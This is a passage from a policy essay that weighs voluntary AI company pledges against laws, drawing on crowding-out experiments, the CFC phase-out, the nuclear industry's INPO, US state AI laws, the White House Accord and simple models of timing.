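Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter law, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. The study also simulated how these changes in opinion might affect political contests over regulation.

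| Voluntary programme | Simulated contests in which the pro-regulation side prevailed |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies join, modest limit | 16% |
| All companies join, demanding limit | 4% |

Programmes that only half of the industry joined apparently made little difference.

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a law would bring benefits of 10 at a cost of 6. If a voluntary programme already delivers 5 of those benefits, the law adds only 5 and is no longer worth its cost. But if the programme delivers only 2, the law still adds 8, and its supporters should keep supporting it. In the simulations, however, the modest programme reduced the law's chances nearly as much as the demanding one. People seem to have paid more attention to how many companies took part than to what those companies did. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective.

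The figures probably overstate the danger in a real campaign. Participants answered straight after reading about the programme, but in practice the industry's opponents would be calling it a sham. Participants also had to assume that every company had joined, which rarely happens. And the percentages describe simulated contests, where a small change in opinion can reverse many close results, so they don't mean that two-thirds of the supporters changed their minds.

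### When company action raises support for a law

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies to test whether public support for a law requiring a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, rises or falls after companies adopt that practice. They found that an announced change could increase support, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators use endorsements from companies when explaining a bill to the public.

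Dana and Nadler's results may seem to conflict with those of Malhotra and colleagues because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. The law in the packaging experiment went further than the companies had, while the laws in Dana and Nadler's studies required what companies were already doing. A pledge may well make a law with the same content more popular and a stricter law less popular, much as it does in the veto player example. The studies also covered different practices, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the results.

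A campaigner who wins a pledge should therefore decide quickly which law to ask for. Campaigners can cite the company as evidence for a bill that extends the pledge to the rest of the industry. If the bill goes well beyond the pledge, they need to explain publicly why the pledge isn't enough, preferably before the company announces it.

The public mostly doesn't want companies in charge of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries, who on average preferred government authority to private authority and safety to innovation. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

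Voluntary commitments might reduce support for laws if they make people trust AI companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found, in most of its statistical models, that people who trusted the industry tended to support regulation less. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology firms. Both results are correlational, and neither survey shows how opinion changes after a company makes a promise.

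### Spray cans and the first CFC ban

In the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), company commitments both replaced laws and prepared the way for them. These chemicals served as coolants in refrigerators, propellants in spray cans and foaming agents in insulation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The damage would build up over decades from an enormous number of small releases.

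*There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the CFC case from the perspective of DuPont, the largest producer. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science and warned that industries worth $8 billion a year were at stake.

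Companies that sold spray cans acted first. In June 1975, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, gave up CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company, now SC Johnson, says it had removed CFCs from its production lines by 17 June, while Maxwell and Briscoe say it announced that it intended to. Other large consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

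These withdrawals made a federal ban easier, but they probably didn't trigger it. A government task force had already made its decision conditional on a report from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy confirmed the theory in September 1976, although it advised waiting, and federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month. This sequence suggests that the science prompted the proposal, though Maxwell and Briscoe also connect it with the fall in demand. By 1977 the phase-out would affect only a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans Americans bought each year, according to the CPSC, the consumer safety regulator, and most of the others used different propellants. Some of those cans had probably never contained CFCs, but regulators could see from them that spray cans worked without CFCs.

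The agencies issued the ban in March 1978. Aerosols had accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the ban cut the amount of CFCs in them by about 95%, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1993). Some of that reduction may be due to companies that had already switched away from CFCs.

This success made wider limits on CFCs harder to pass. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, according to its *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). It proposed wider limits in 1980 but didn't get them adopted. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the public and the media had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. DuPont had also helped to organise a new trade association against the limits, though Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the industry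 still needed one.

This fits the crowding-out hypothesis, with two qualifications. First, a law had done as much as the companies to solve the visible part of the problem, so a partial law may reduce pressure just as a voluntary step does. Second, the public's boredom was only one cause. Scientists had also lowered their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider rules. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than cancelled out the earlier decline in CFC use.

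### Why DuPont supported a treaty

DuPont couldn't have replaced the remaining CFCs just by deciding to. Its scientists had identified substitutes in the late 1970s, and Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 the company patented a way of making the leading one, HFC-134a. But the alternatives were too toxic or too expensive to compete. DuPont expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs were legal. When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the research.

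British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and EPA officials said only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from accumulating. Industry representatives came to believe strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted. DuPont's scientists also concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. In September 1986 the company announced it would support international limits.

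The 1978 ban had given DuPont reasons to prefer a treaty. It had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade. European producers had kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market. Another American law without a treaty would have repeated that experience. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and it would create a market for expensive substitutes, where DuPont's research gave it an advantage.

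DuPont's change of position resembles Lyon and Salant's mechanism, since a company that had paid for one restriction wanted its rivals to face the next one too. But most of the earlier cost came from a law and from DuPont's customers, and nobody had persuaded the company to restrain itself. DuPont also tried to shape the treaty it supported, and asked for 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten.

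Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, as EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records. DuPont had still not promised to stop making these CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 commitment. He did not yet think the evidence called for drastic cuts. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, presents the letter as part of a campaign against effective controls.

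Eleven days later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would phase out production, a decision that the business school INSEAD (2026) calls historic in a teaching case. The new evidence best explains the timing, but the treaty had already made the decision much cheaper for DuPont because customers now needed substitutes.

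DuPont's 1988 decision came after the 1987 treaty, but it made a stronger agreement easier to reach. Falkner (2005) describes the original agreement as only a partial solution that later developments transformed. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. DuPont didn't act far ahead of these deadlines. According to Smith (1998), it continued to manufacture CFCs between 1988 and 1995 while it tried to introduce substitutes.

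Companies prepared the way for a law on spray cans, where the alternatives were cheap and consumers could choose them. With coolants, companies would not switch to alternatives until a law created a market for them. A costly limit on AI would probably be more like the coolant case.

### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its inspectors visit each plant, grade it and report to the company's chief executive. The public doesn't see the grades, but other chief executives hear about them, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

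The utilities had an unusually strong reason to watch each other, because another serious accident anywhere could have shut down all their reactors. Companies that contribute to a slow risk rarely have this motive, because no single chatbot or herd of cattle is likely to cause a disaster that shuts down its whole industry.

Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government, because it had no power to close a reactor. It understood the management problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania earlier and in more detail than most outsiders could have, but it had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility that its senior management was to blame, and both the chairman and the president left in 1988.

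INPO's training programme first delayed a rule and then supplied its content. In a law signed in January 1983, Congress told the NRC to regulate the training of plant staff. The NRC instead issued a policy statement in 1985 that relied on INPO's accreditation programme. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had asked for binding requirements, and the NRC issued them in 1993, using the same systematic approach to training that INPO had promoted.

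Annual unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so we can't tell from these figures how much INPO contributed.

### From the Seoul commitments to state laws

AI developers wrote their safety frameworks before any American law required them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set the thresholds at which the company considered severe risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

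Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published frameworks, so many of the signatories either missed the deadline or published nothing that observers counted as a framework. But legislators could use the published frameworks as a starting point for laws.

California's legislature had first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. There is little sign that he thought the Seoul commitments had made a law unnecessary, so crowding out doesn't explain the veto well.

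A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to the California law.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
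|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised | Required | Required |
| Hold back a model if the risk is too high | Promised | Not required | Not required |
| Report serious incidents to the state | No specific promise | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees who report dangers and requires faster notice when lives are at immediate risk. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

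California and New York each passed a law once the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped and the bill mostly required what leading companies had already agreed to do. This matches the veto player example, but it would also have happened if both governors simply preferred lighter regulation, so two cases aren't enough to establish that the commitments caused it. The cases do support the idea of a template, since legislators could require a document that most of the affected companies had already written.

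The laws left out the most important promise made in Seoul, to stop if necessary, but they gave someone outside the company the power to object. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI interpreted the framework differently. Before 2026 this dispute would have been about the company's reputation, but SB 53 allowed the state's attorney general to take it to court.

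Making a promise enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a vague framework is legally safer to publish than a precise one. Anthropic already keeps the framework the law requires separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, so legislators who want to make good practice compulsory may have to write more of it into the law themselves.

### What the companies have lobbied for

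OpenAI has supported regulation in general much more readily than particular laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In 2022, however, the company had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That August, while SB 53 was before the legislature, it asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements.

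The political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to finance went further. In November 2025 it chose as its first target Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, but legislators in other states could still infer that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The company has long preferred one national system to many state ones, but its support for making the rules compulsory is new. One explanation, based on Lyon and Salant's model, is that a rule for everyone had become more attractive to OpenAI because it had just interrupted its own training while its rivals could carry on. It was also facing public anger over the Hugging Face break-in, which gave it a good reason to sound cooperative. Both motives may be real, but the need to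 sound cooperative could fade within months.

Anthropic fits the model more easily. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after amendments, endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. A company that has already paid for safety work loses less from a law that requires it. But Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they had spent anything on safety, so that spending may not be why the company favours regulation.

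Campaigners can test how serious a company is by checking whether the bill it supports requires anything the company doesn't already do, and how the bill would affect state laws. A mandatory national law could still leave developers with fewer obligations than before if it required only a published framework and cancelled stronger state rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

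In Malhotra and colleagues' terms, the accord is broad and shallow. It includes nearly all the leading American developers and commits each to fairly little, the combination that protected companies with the least burden on them in the simulations. It may also satisfy the most important veto player, since a president who says he will never "stifle" AI could cite the six signatures as a reason to veto a bill. The public has less reason to be satisfied, because companies scored an average of only 53% on the commitments they made to the Biden White House.

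Those earlier commitments nevertheless suggest that the accord won't necessarily block a law. Three months after the first companies made them, Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The voluntary promises led quickly to legal duties because Biden wanted both, whereas Trump has so far wanted only the promises.

The accord could still prepare the way for a later law, as INPO's training programme did. Auditors who spend a year inside these companies will learn which checks are possible and what they cost, and legislators could then require the checks that worked. In the nuclear case, though, Congress had already ordered the regulator to make a rule, and a court enforced that order. No statute orders a regulator to make a rule for the companies in the accord, so the auditors' findings could go unused indefinitely.

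The easiest federal law to imagine is one that makes the accord's audits compulsory, since six likely opponents have already accepted the idea. Even that law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The speed limit that Amodei later proposed is much less likely, because it would cost the companies far more and conflict directly with what the president has said. Campaigners might do best to act now, while the auditors are new and the Hugging Face attack is recent, by asking each signatory to support a bill that requires the same audits from everyone and leaves state laws in place.

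## How the time available changes the choice

The choice between pressing companies and pressing governments depends partly on how much time is left before the harm becomes impossible to reverse. A campaign for a law can take years to succeed, and the law can take several more to come into force. If that is too late, a promise from a few companies would do more good, even though it is weaker than a law.

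### Campos's forecast

Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), an online essay he drafted with Amber Dawn Ace, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Campos used 2030 as a dividing line. If AGI arrived earlier, he expected one of fewer than 15 companies to build it and governments to act too late. He thought politicians would respond only if voters cared, and that public opinion would probably take more than seven years to shift that much.

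| Campos's claim if AGI arrives before 2030 | His probability |
|---|---|
| An organisation already trying to build AGI will succeed first | 85% |
| National policy won't have strong positive effects | 70% |
| A few suppliers will still control computing power | 60% |
| Corporate governance is a more promising focus than it would be with a later arrival | 75% |
| Large-scale coordination deserves more caution than it would with a later arrival | 80% |

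Campos's example of a "strong" policy was a rule forcing developers to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. By that standard, a law that only required companies to publish a safety plan wouldn't count.

The 75% probability is about how corporate governance work before 2030 compares with the same work after 2030, not how companies compare with governments. Someone could accept it and still think a legislature is the better target in both periods. Misha Yagudin replied to the essay that a probability of being "more promising" doesn't show how much more promising. In his own replies, Campos did compare the two targets directly, calling corporate governance "significantly more tractable and neglected" than rules on training, but he gave no number.

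### How the forecast has held up

More than half of the time between the essay and 2030 has passed. As Campos expected, most of the leading developers in late 2026 were already working in 2022. The exceptions include xAI, which was founded in 2023, and his ranking of likely builders didn't name Anthropic. He has also been right about Congress so far. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no single federal law governs AI, even though legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 bills on the subject by July.

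Public opinion moved in less than four years, and indifference is no longer the main obstacle that Campos expected it to be. In a September 2026 poll reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and building sites rather than catastrophe, since voters in the same elections approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

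Governments also got involved sooner than he expected, as Haydn Belfield had predicted in a reply to the essay. Belfield compared AI to cyber weapons, which private contractors often build but governments fund and direct. In July 2026 the Trump administration began deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in all but name.

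The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that an executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So the government acted within months, but through private requests that outsiders can't examine. Its controls mainly concern who may use a finished model, so they fall short of Campos's example and do little about slow risks.

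His 70% forecast may therefore still come true, though one of the main reasons he gave for it has failed. This matters to anyone repeating the argument today, because the remaining obstacle is a president who opposes limits and whose term ends on a known date.

### Tallarita's objection

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that company governance can't do this job for long. OpenAI's board had just fired Sam Altman and taken him back.

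OpenAI had tried to solve the usual problem of directors answering to investors by giving a nonprofit board control of the business and investors no formal say. But a governance structure can leave the people whose skills make a company valuable free to go elsewhere, and Microsoft could offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell (2024) explains that Tallarita compared this to buying the company without paying its shareholders.

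Tallarita then considered a company whose ban on putting profit first had no loopholes. He expected it to raise less money than rivals that left the matter vague, because investors want profits. The most restrained company would then fall behind, like the firm that stops alone in the ten-firm example.

He also argued that corporate governance relies on giving someone the right to decide when something unforeseen happens, and that this right is useless if nobody can control the AI or switch it off. He therefore wanted legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (2023) quotes him as saying that good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase" but can't be a long-term substitute for public control.

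This last argument applies to a sudden loss of control. With a slow risk, there would be years in which people could still switch the systems off but would have reasons not to. The arguments about staff and capital apply to both kinds of risk and are the stronger part of his case.

Campos and Tallarita disagree less than they seem to. Both think company governance is useful for a while, and Campos was writing about a future in which the dangerous moment comes within that period. Gadinis (2026) offers a reason to keep working on companies even afterwards. He argues that company law and disclosure rules limit what a company can do but don't set its direction, so companies themselves write most of the content of AI governance.

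### A pledge now or a law later

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the time available affects the comparison. Suppose a harmful activity does the same damage every year. The unit of benefit is a "year of full prevention", so 1 means preventing all the damage of one year.

A pledge starts at year 1 and covers 30% of the harm, and companies keep 60% of it. It therefore prevents 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 of the harm each year. A law starts at year 6 and covers 90% of the harm with 90% compliance, so it prevents 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 each year. If *p* is the chance that the law passes, the expected totals after *t* years (with *t* at least 6) are:

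pledge = 0.18 × (*t* − 1)

law = *p* × 0.81 × (*t* − 6)

| Years from now | Pledge | Law certain to pass | Law with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 19.4 | 5.8 |

A law that is certain to pass overtakes the pledge after about 7.4 years, less than a year and a half after it takes effect. A law with a 30% chance of passing takes about 20 years. If the chance is below 22%, then on average the law never catches up, because 22% of 0.81 is about 0.18.

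The same numbers limit the damage a pledge can do by making a law less likely. Over 20 years, a 30% chance of the law is worth 3.40 and the pledge is worth 3.42. A pledge that removed that whole chance would therefore leave the total about the same, and one that removed much less would still do net good.

Campaigners should worry more about a pledge reducing a law's chances when the law is likely to pass. A law with a 70% chance of passing has an expected value of 7.9 over 20 years without a pledge. The pledge is worth 3.42 if the law fails but only 0.9 if it passes, because it adds nothing once the law is in force. The pledge therefore does net harm if it lowers the law's chance by more than about 19 percentage points, and experiments on crowding out suggest that a broad, shallow pledge might do so.

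### Changing one number

The 20-year figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, only one of them changes.

| Change to the example | When a certain law overtakes the pledge | When a law with a 30% chance overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 years | 20 years |
| Companies keep 30% of the pledge | 6.6 years | 8.9 years |
| Companies drop the pledge after five years | 7.1 years | 9.7 years |
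| The law starts at year 11 | 13.9 years | 40 years |
| Compliance with the law is 50% | 9.3 years | Never |

If companies drop the pledge after five years, a law with only a 30% chance of passing overtakes the pledge in half the time. The big American banks stayed in their climate alliance for less than four years, so such an early exit is realistic.

Weak enforcement has the opposite effect. The American government's centre for testing AI models has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A law that depended on such a body could easily fall well short of 90% compliance. Campaigners who get a law passed may then have to campaign for the money to enforce it.

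The law's chance of passing also matters. If it rises from 30% to 50%, the law overtakes the pledge after 10 years instead of 20. A campaigner who accepts Campos's view of timing should reconsider the choice whenever an election or a scandal changes the odds.

### How a slow risk can have an early deadline

A slow risk does not always leave time for a law, because the period in which people can still prevent the harm may end long before most of the harm arrives. This can happen through lock-in, when a change becomes very hard to reverse. A new coal plant, for example, may emit carbon dioxide for forty years, but those emissions are easiest to prevent before anyone has paid for the plant.

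Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment contains a similar deadline. People may lose the leverage to reverse the change once states and companies no longer need their work, and this could happen before their lives become much worse. An ordinary election could therefore come too late.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes another form, premature value lock-in. People might hand decisions to AI systems built around hastily chosen values, or use technology to stop themselves or their descendants from seriously considering other values. According to the note, a hasty choice is particularly likely if AI advances quickly.

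Lock-in changes the calculation because preventing damage helps only before the total reaches a threshold. Suppose one unit of damage builds up each year and the damage becomes irreversible at 10 units. The pledge, which prevents 18% of each year's damage, delays that point only from year 10 to year 12. A law that starts at year 6 delays it to about year 27.

Without the pledge, a law that starts at year 11 comes a year too late. If the pledge is already in force, only 9.2 units have built up by then, and the law can delay the threshold until about year 15. The pledge's two-year delay therefore determines whether the law starts in time to have any effect. This is the best version of Vandenbergh and Gilligan's argument that private action gains time. It fails if legislators relax because of the pledge and pass the law two years later than they otherwise would have.

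Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, or whether there is a single one. Some forms of dependence may be reversible, as when a country pays to rebuild an industry it had let decline. The possibility of lock-in is a reason to act early, but campaigners can't infer from it that acting in year 6 would be soon enough and acting in year 11 would be too late.

### Starting before there is a majority

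Campos took the slowness of legislation as a reason to put less effort into it if AGI arrives soon. It is also a reason to start early. In the original example, starting a year later loses 0.18 years of prevention for the pledge and 0.81 × 0.30 = 0.24 years for the law, so delaying the law loses more, provided that the deadline is well beyond year 6. Campos partly agreed, advising anyone whose plan relied on large-scale coordination before 2030 to start building coalitions within the next few years.

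Early work can seem pointless when the government isn't interested. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, addresses the period after the Paris AI summit of early 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends three kinds of work:

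- Make better arguments for AI safety to officials or the public.
- Develop policies that reduce AI risks and also serve goals the government already has, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks.
- Draft proposals that have no chance today, so that they are ready when an incident or a change of government creates interest.

She warns against presenting a safety policy as something else. Her second kind of work should suit sudden risks better than slow ones, because a minister can see the point of preparing for a cyberattack next year, while few existing goals require a government to limit its reliance on AI. Work on slow risks therefore depends more on drafting proposals in advance.

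Political interest has since returned, after the attack on Hugging Face and the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and let them require meaningful human oversight. Both powers are also relevant to slow risks.

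Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would still take effect only 18 months after it is signed. If Trump signed it in mid-2027, most of it would apply from around the start of 2029. If supporters had to wait for his successor, who takes office in January 2029, most of it would apply from the middle of 2030 at the earliest, after Campos's dividing line. One provision largely avoids this delay by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

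Supporters could avoid the wait by overriding a veto, but that requires two-thirds of each chamber. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, an override could require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster, and the Democrats have just taken full control of six more.

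The White House Accord shows how much faster a pledge can start. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after signing, and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord and the SAFE AI Act resemble the pledge and the law in the calculation, except that nobody yet knows how much of the accord the companies will keep.

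### Do short timelines offer more influence?

Forethought questions the argument that people should plan around the earliest plausible date for the full automation of AI research because danger is greatest then and few others will have had time to help. It compares how much good a given effort would do if full automation came at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

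The note values work to prevent AI takeover by multiplying how much the work reduces the risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. It estimates that this future would be worth 30–50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027. A very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one gives institutions more time to prepare. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

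Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might manage that. Funders probably do more good on medium timelines, because a new field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. But the note calls many of its inputs "illegible guesses" and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have favoured the short timeline.

The note's other conclusion matters more for slow risks. Work to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over, such as preventing a few people from gaining extreme power, probably has the most influence if automation is more than ten years away. The note leaves open whether such work can achieve more on long timelines, but the work is more likely to matter then because a takeover is less likely to make it irrelevant.

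Forethought agrees with Campos that influence over companies is likely to fall with time. People worried about AI safety currently work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. Over the next decade, governments may take control of AI projects or China may take the lead, and either change would make those contacts much less useful. But political work can become more valuable with time, because a candidate elected to a state legislature now may hold a more powerful office in 2035.

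So people with access to companies have good reason to use it soon, and people who could build political influence have good reason to start soon. The point about access applies to only one community, though. A trade union or consumer group with no contacts at OpenAI has no such advantage to lose, so it should ignore that point when choosing a target.

### When to divide the effort

Uncertainty about the deadline isn't enough to justify working on both channels. Suppose the harm is equally likely to become irreversible at year 5 or year 20, and only prevention before that date counts. In the original example, the pledge is then worth an average of 2.1 years of prevention, and a law with a 30% chance is worth 1.7. If the law's chance were 60%, it would be worth 3.4, making it the better choice even though it would come too late half the time. If every extra person achieved as much as the last,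 a campaign would achieve the most by putting everyone on whichever option was worth more.

Dividing the effort makes sense when extra people achieve less and less. Suppose a campaign has four staff. The first to work on the law raises its chance of passing by 4 percentage points, and the next three add 3, 2 and 1. The first to work on companies raises the share of the pledge they keep by 8 points, and the next three add 6, 4 and 2. Over 20 years, leaving aside any overlap between the pledge and the law, the results are:

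| How the four staff divide | Added years of prevention |
|---|---|
| All on the law | 1.1 |
| All on companies | 1.1 |
| Two on each | 1.6 |

The result reverses if a channel requires a minimum amount of effort to work. If two people can't get a legislator's attention but four can, a campaign of four should choose one target. Dividing the campaign can also create conflict within an organisation, because staff who have negotiated private access to a company may hesitate when colleagues want to criticise it in front of legislators.

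A movement can divide its effort even if each group in it specialises. Commenting on Campos's essay, alexrjl objected to planning around a single date. He pointed out that a two-year change in someone's best guess shifts the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, which can't justify staking everything on an early arrival. Campos agreed that large funders should hedge across dates, but thought individuals and most organisations would do better to pick a date and try to solve their part of the problem by then. This division of labour is sensible as long as the funders hedge. If every group picks the same early date, nobody will build support for the laws that matter later.

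Some work supports action by both companies and governments, so campaigners don't have to choose between them. Cibralic and colleagues separate the steps that businesses and civil society can take under existing law from later steps that need coordination, and identify private efforts that could inform public policy. Outside auditing is the clearest current example. The other two bills before Congress, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations to check models, and the auditors hired under the White House Accord could gain the experience those organisations would need.

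Ball (2025) proposes a more formal combination, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives companies a reason to join before anyone forces them to, and it lets the government correct lax certifiers. But a developer that expected to fail certification could stay out and accept the risk of being sued. Lawsuits over misuse also do little to deter a harm that nobody can trace to a single company.
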